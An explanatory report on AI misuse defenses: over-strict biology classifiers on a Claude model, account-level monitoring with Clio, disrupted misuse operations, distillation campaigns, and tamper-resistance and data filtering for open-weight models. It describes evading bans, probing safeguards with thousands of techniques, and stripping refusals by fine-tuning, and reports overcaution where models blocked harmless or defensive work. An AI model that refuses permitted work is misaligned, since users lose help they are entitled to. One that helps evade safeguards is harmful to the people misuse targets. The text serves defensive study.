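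Users had complained about excessive blocking even before the suspension. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to show how strict the filters were. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one coding benchmark, it passed every prompt to Opus 4.8.

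As with malware detectors, most alarms are false when harmful cases are rare. If the classifiers flag 4 percent of a million sessions, but only one session in 10,000 is harmful, at least 39,900 of the 40,000 flagged sessions are harmless. If each repair broadens the filters a little, the number of legitimate users' sessions flagged can keep growing.

Anthropic later reduced the blocking of harmless requests, but this took longer than the June repair. It had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The resulting update, announced on August 7, cut biology handovers by about 85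 percent in the company's tests.

After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not publish the share the classifier missed. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

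### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him explaining that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches.

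Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay was meant to make the model harder to steal and better aligned with people's intentions and values. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others.

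Classifiers can become inadequate even if nobody finds a new way past them. A rough measure of the harm from misuse is

expected harm = number of attempts × share that get through × harm from each success

If a new model triples the harm an attacker can do with each success, the classifiers must let through only a third as many attempts to keep the expected harm the same. Attackers may also make more attempts, because a better model is more useful to them.

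Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad biology blocks. In August it defended that decision, saying that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

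## Monitoring AI services for changing misuse

A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time can miss misuse that is visible only across many. In one early case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. AI companies therefore also monitor what accounts do over days or weeks and compare them with each other.

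Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company monitors for misuse. Investigators review suspicious activity found through detection tools, staff, outside partners or public information and, where they can, work out who is behind it. Anthropic bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its classifiers. It sometimes shares the findings with governments and other companies, often including indicators such as web domains and social media accounts that the same group may use elsewhere.

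### Rare misuse among millions of conversations

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones. If it also catches 90 of the malicious ones, the share of flagged conversations that are malicious is

90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09 percent

or about one in 1,100. At five minutes each, checking every flag would take more than 8,300 hours, which is over four years of full-time work for one person. Banning every flagged user automatically would be quick, but nearly all of those users would be innocent.

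Counting flags by account can help a great deal. Suppose the conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 each, and five of those accounts produced all the malicious ones. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless account gets at least three is

P(3 or more) ≈ (20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 1.1 in a million

Only about six harmless accounts would reach three flags, while all five malicious ones almost certainly would. Investigators would then examine about 11 accounts instead of 100,000 conversations.

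In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same accounts. A security researcher may set off the same classifier every day, so many more innocent accounts would reach three flags than if false alarms were independent. Counting flags per account also fails if the malicious conversations come from 100 different accounts, because the provider then has to work out which accounts belong together.

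### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, that can reveal such connections. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, for instance by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
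3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can explore.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94 percent accuracy. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

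Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can connect accounts that use different wording, and analysts don't need to know in advance what to look for. Anthropic ran it after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections, to try to find kinds of misuse that nobody had predicted.

Clio can also find mistakes in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers. The two generally agreed across groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or were discussing the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

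Clio only finds patterns that many conversations share, so it is much less useful for detecting a single conversation about a biological weapon. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a type of misuse is absent. They treat the groups of conversations it finds as leads for staff to investigate, and Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on them.

### Three operations

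Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread more easily and evade immunity better.

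The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but investigators still looked into who had sent it. They found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, but that month it banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and informed governments and other AI companies.

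The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks, they were developing it through ordinary subscriptions under new identities and had changed it to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't say when the platform started, so it is unclear how long it had access in total.

Another operation used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 fake news websites. Anthropic traced it to a French advertising agency that seemed to support whichever side was paying. Rewriting a news story is a common request, and coordination between the sites was a much clearer sign of deception. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The network registered its domains in mid-2025, so it probably ran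 for several months before Anthropic removed the account behind it. The network published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers. Anthropic does not report whether the agency returned.

A network of more than 20 dating apps is the clearest example of misuse that a single exchange could not reveal. A Chinese studio advertised the service as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people customers met. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave information to Apple, Google and other AI companies. It does not report how long the apps had been running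 or whether the studio tried to return.

There is therefore little evidence about what happens after a ban. In the virology case, the ban interrupted the activity only briefly. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake news had used 29 Claude accounts one after another. Anthropic expected this person to try again and built detectors for the operation's habits, which may be harder to replace than an account.

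### Thousands of accounts working together

The largest networks of coordinated accounts in Anthropic's report were collecting training data for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic does not allow other companies to use it to copy Claude's abilities without permission.

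On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about distillation. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to CyberScoop, the companies allegedly used sophisticated systems to route millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China's embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China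 is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

Anthropic's figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to notice one account at a time. The last column of the table uses them to calculate the average number of requests per account per day.

| Company | Requests to Claude | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million on the busiest day | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
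| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 in 20 days | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot AI | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 |

A person using Claude for work could easily send 6 or 13 requests a day. Most of the requests were for help with programming, reasoning and similar tasks, so their content would not always stand out either. Anthropic instead looks for irregular activity that links accounts to the same reselling network. The figures are only reliable if Anthropic attributed the accounts correctly, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

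When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July. Because a company can replace individual accounts so easily, Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a network and act against all its accounts.

### Banning now or later

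An immediate ban or refusal prevents further harm from that account, but it also helps attackers learn what the provider can detect. One AI company that wanted Claude's private reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then ran a much larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

If the provider waits, it can find more of the linked accounts before the attacker knows about the investigation. The formula for jailbreak repairs also applies here. If W is the time the provider spends investigating before it bans an operation, and R the time the operation needs to return, then

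share of time with access = W / (W + R)

The result depends only on the ratio of R to W, so a longer investigation reduces the time with access only if it increases R by a larger factor than it increases W.

| Provider's approach | Investigation (W) | Time to return (R) | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the first account found | 1 day | 0, because a spare account is ready | 100 percent |
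| Ban a few linked accounts | 7 days | 3 days | 70 percent |
| Ban the whole network | 21 days | 60 days | 26 percent |

These numbers are invented, and a provider cannot know R in advance. In the virology case, even banning every account that investigators had found kept the operator out for only a few days.

The formula also treats every day of access as equally harmful. That may be roughly right for distillation or fake news, where harm builds up gradually, but it describes hacking poorly. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group needed only hours to get into one software company and steal data in bulk, so quietly watching an attacker for three weeks could be disastrous for the victims. In biology, a single answer might matter more than months of access.

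A provider can avoid part of this dilemma by refusing dangerous requests immediately and leaving the account open while it investigates. The refusals still give the attacker some information, but they don't reveal which other accounts the provider has linked to the attacker. This works only if the classifier reliably recognizes dangerous requests. If investigators learn that a group is using harmless-looking requests to break into computers, they have a strong reason to ban the group at once and warn the victims.

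### Identity checks and restricted models

Bans would last longer if accounts were harder to replace. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorized reselling, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who do not. Similarly, closing spammers' payment accounts worked because new ones took time and money to obtain.

Identity checks give less protection when attackers use someone else's access. Businesses connect their software to Claude with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month, accessing Claude only through stolen keys. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners, who would have passed an identity check.

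Providers can also restrict public access to their most capable models, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The company has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and it found no malicious hacking with any Fable or Mythos model. Restricted access probably contributed to these results, though Fable is public and has benefited from strong classifiers instead.

Attackers try to get into restricted programs. A Russian-speaking criminal group broke into an AI vendor's test system, stole its keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. Each organization with access to a restricted model is another place to protect.

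Even so, Anthropic considers programs for trusted users the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. It bases this partly on two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Similar work can produce painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic's classifier had let most of it through by design, since a stricter one would also have blocked medical research. Knowing who researchers are and where they work can help a provider decide what to allow when the technical questions look the same for either purpose.

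Verified access can also reduce the harm that safeguards do to defenders. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports that when the company Hugging Face was investigating a breach in July 2026, its main cloud-based AI model refused to analyze the evidence. A provider that had already verified the company's security team could have allowed the work. Independent researchers and small organizations may find it harder to qualify for verified access.

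### Moving to another provider

People who lose access to one model can try another. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. Similarly, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on stronger models.

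Such moves are a partial success for the defense if the other model is much less capable. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But if a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the misuse may continue much as before.

Companies can limit misuse by sharing what they find. Anthropic discovered a Kenyan operation after OpenAI sent a tip about people who had returned to OpenAI's service. The operation produced batches of 50 political posts made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Sharing does not help once the misuse moves to a model that people run on their own computers. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but did not affect the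 system already in use.

### The cost to privacy

To investigate misuse across accounts, a provider has to keep and examine records of what people say to its models. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both protections and lets a few authorized staff trace results to individual accounts, because investigators have to identify an account before they can act against it.

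The research version may also leak more than Anthropic's audit suggested. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), using invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public collection. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and could read the resulting descriptions. The attack recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases and was almost never wrong when it named an illness. It succeeded less often when Clio processed more conversations.

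Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. An outside audit in 2026 did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think it failed to consider attackers who add their own conversations. The attack matters most when a provider publishes Clio's descriptions or shares them with outsiders. It matters less for safety investigations, whose results stay with a few employees, although those employees can see more.

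Stronger privacy protection can also hide misuse. Some business customers have agreements that prevent Anthropic from retaining their conversations, and the virology platform sent requests through a service with this protection. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain at least some data to detect dangerous biology work. Retaining data would give investigators more evidence but expose more harmless and confidential research if the records leaked.

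### Undetected misuse

Threat reports describe the misuse that providers found and chose to publish. Anthropic says its September cases were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. In a separate analysis of hacking, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Neither set of cases can be used to calculate what share of misuse the company detects.

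In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of attackers' prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on a user's computer. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

The models' safeguards gave little protection in these cases. Most of the attackers got the help they wanted without any sophisticated technique, although some models refused or asked for proof of permission. One model supplied a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic before it objected. Another attacker switched to a model without safeguards.

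Attackers who got help from a model did not always succeed. Cisco Talos found that skilled attackers gained far more than beginners, who often ended up with tools they could not improve. In one operation, an AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions over two sessions and found a way to watch private camera recordings, but it failed to take over a server. Another user's password-guessing tool tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A French-speaking attacker with modest programming skills did better, scanning 9,180 computers and collecting passwords and source code from 54 systems.

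These attackers were careless enough to expose their files, so they may not be typical either. Logs on an attacker's computer record the model's answers, but not whether the provider later flagged the account. The study is good evidence that models often help attackers, but weaker evidence about how well account-level monitoring works.

Providers and outside researchers could estimate the amount of undetected misuse by comparing their findings, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching them. Suppose a provider finds 80 operations in a year, outside researchers find 50, and 20 are on both lists. The provider found 20 of the researchers' 50, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all operations, the total would be

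80 × 50 / 20 = 200

Together, the two lists contain 110 different operations, so about 90 would have escaped both. The true number would probably be higher, because careless operations are easier for everyone to find and so more likely to appear on both lists. To make this estimate, researchers would have to tell providers which accounts appear in the logs they recover, and providers would have to disclose how many of those accounts they had already caught.

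## Open-weight models, where defenses cannot be updated

AI companies can ban accounts, block requests and repair filters only while a model runs on computers they control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can run a private copy without these defenses.

An attacker who downloads a model can make as many unmonitored attempts as their computers allow. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers relied on accounts exempt from bans, but an attacker running a downloaded model doesn't need an account, so they can't be banned. Classifiers are also separate programs, so the attacker can run the model without them.

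The developer cannot repair downloaded copies either. A jailbreak that takes experts hours to find in a hosted model may stop working within days, but it keeps working in a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only where people adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. They also warn that an altered copy, once shared, can reach many people who could not have altered the model themselves. For now, they expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse the largest open models, because running and retraining them takes so much computing and expertise.

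Lasting safeguards therefore have to be part of the model before release. Developers can train the model to resist later alteration, or they can keep dangerous material out of its training data.

### Training models to resist alteration

A model that has learned to refuse a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it, so further training can bring the answers back. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses meant to make this harder. They often measure how many training steps a defense withstands, where each step adjusts the model's parameters slightly after a batch of examples.

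*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams tested the defenses, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues then ran their own, larger retest. They tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test.

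Every model ended up with a harmfulness score above 0.74. The best defense, TAR, lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12. But few people would want to use the defended model, because even before any attack it scored only about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version.

The researchers themselves also applied seven defenses to three models. None withstood attack while keeping the model useful, though some did well against a deliberately weak attack. Booster, for example, reduced one model's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and the other defense in this comparison. A developer who had tried only the weak attack could have concluded that Booster worked.

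Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones were about as easy to alter. The 90 percent rule also means that attackers could evade the safeguards while giving up little of a model's ability. Even retraining for harmless purposes weakened the safeguards somewhat, so users can remove them by accident.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

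1. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 90 percent of the training documents passed this check.
2. A small classifier judged the flagged documents, so that the filter could keep ordinary biology texts.

The classifier used less than 1 percent as much compute as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total.

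O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. They had to discard some of the standard multiple-choice questions because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. On a harder version that did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

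The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best defenses added after training. Retraining on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which could be rented for roughly $100. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. The project that produced the material for this test spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

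Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. When a question came with the relevant summary, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what its training left out. Adding a second defense, Circuit Breaking, prevented the models from using the summaries by disrupting their processing of harmful text. But no combination of defenses withstood both supplied information and further training. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it without AI, so the model may add little in simple cases. It could add more by finding and combining many papers.

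Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words from the training data, instead of whole documents, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents gave about one-thirtieth. These ratios measure how little medicine the models learned, not how much computing an attacker would need to restore it. In a separate test, the filtered model was about ten times as resistant to further training as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading "unlearning" method.

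Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the leading open models are more than a hundred times larger than Rathi and Radford's. Larger models may also learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. *TamperBench* tested only defenses that make models refuse, so it doesn't show whether data filtering would survive a similar retest.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking is difficult to filter because it depends on the programming skills that make a model useful, and because defenders also need models that can find flaws.

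### The adaptation buffer

Even if a company protects its best model perfectly, other developers will eventually match it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. One such level is the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the leading models within a year. Toner argues that keeping such an ability scarce forever would require increasingly invasive controls, which would still fail.

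Toner instead recommends using the delay to prepare, and calls it an "adaptation buffer". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to adapt to new capabilities as well as restrict them. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability becomes widely available. Let F be the warning time before the first closed model has the ability, and L the lag until an open model matches it. If defenders need time D to prepare, then

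time without adequate defenses = D − (F + L)

or zero if they finish early. With three months of warning and a six-month lag, defenders who need two years would be exposed for 15 months.

The buffer also limits how long a closed model's safeguards need to last, because attackers gain little by getting past them once an open model can do the same things. But if a jailbreak becomes widely known in the first week, much of the buffer disappears.

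Recent estimates of the lag range from a few months to most of a year. Epoch AI, a research group, combined many tests into one score and found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking. The two groups used different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow between their estimates.

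The lag may be longer than some public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. People can also find ways to improve a model after its release, which would shorten the lag without any new model.

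A single estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones can hide large differences in reliability. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that the open model Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and a failed attempt on a real network might alert someone.

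### What defenders could do in six months

Defenders can complete some preparations within a buffer of several months. Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other critical services improve their security, building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from major attacks. For biology, Toner suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Toner offers these as examples rather than expert recommendations.

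Software companies may also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' computers. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the developers published the repaired code but before users received it. The attacks worked on six releases of Firefox and cost roughly $1,000 each to create. The six-month lag between models does not help much here, because the attacker starts from the defender's repair.

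Other defenses take much longer. Android's switch to memory-safe languages took years to show results, and broadly effective vaccines could take longer still. Work on these defenses has to begin well before a dangerous ability appears. For this reason, Toner recommends better forecasting and modest delays before companies release open models that match the leading ones. The strategy could still fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats appear at once.

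### The case for open release

Open-weight models also help people study AI and defend against it. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, examine how a model works internally and repeat each other's experiments. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that open models increase competition and give more countries a say in how AI develops.

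Users of an open model also depend less on one company or government. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, every customer lost access, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when its main cloud-based model refused to help with its July breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's experience clearly shows that open models can help defenders, but it is weaker evidence that they help defenders more than attackers overall.

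One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology problems that could matter for weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other open models did about as well, so the release probably added little risk on that measure.

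But every developer can make the same argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each release raised the total risk by 10 percent, seven releases would nearly double it, although each might seem acceptable by itself.

Tse and colleagues, a group that includes a leading open-weight developer, conclude that developers should set stricter limits for open releases than for hosted models because they cannot add protections after release. Applying such limits requires testing how a model behaves after someone alters it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. US government reviews don't yet fill this gap, since the White House's voluntary framework for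 reviewing hacking risks does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web.
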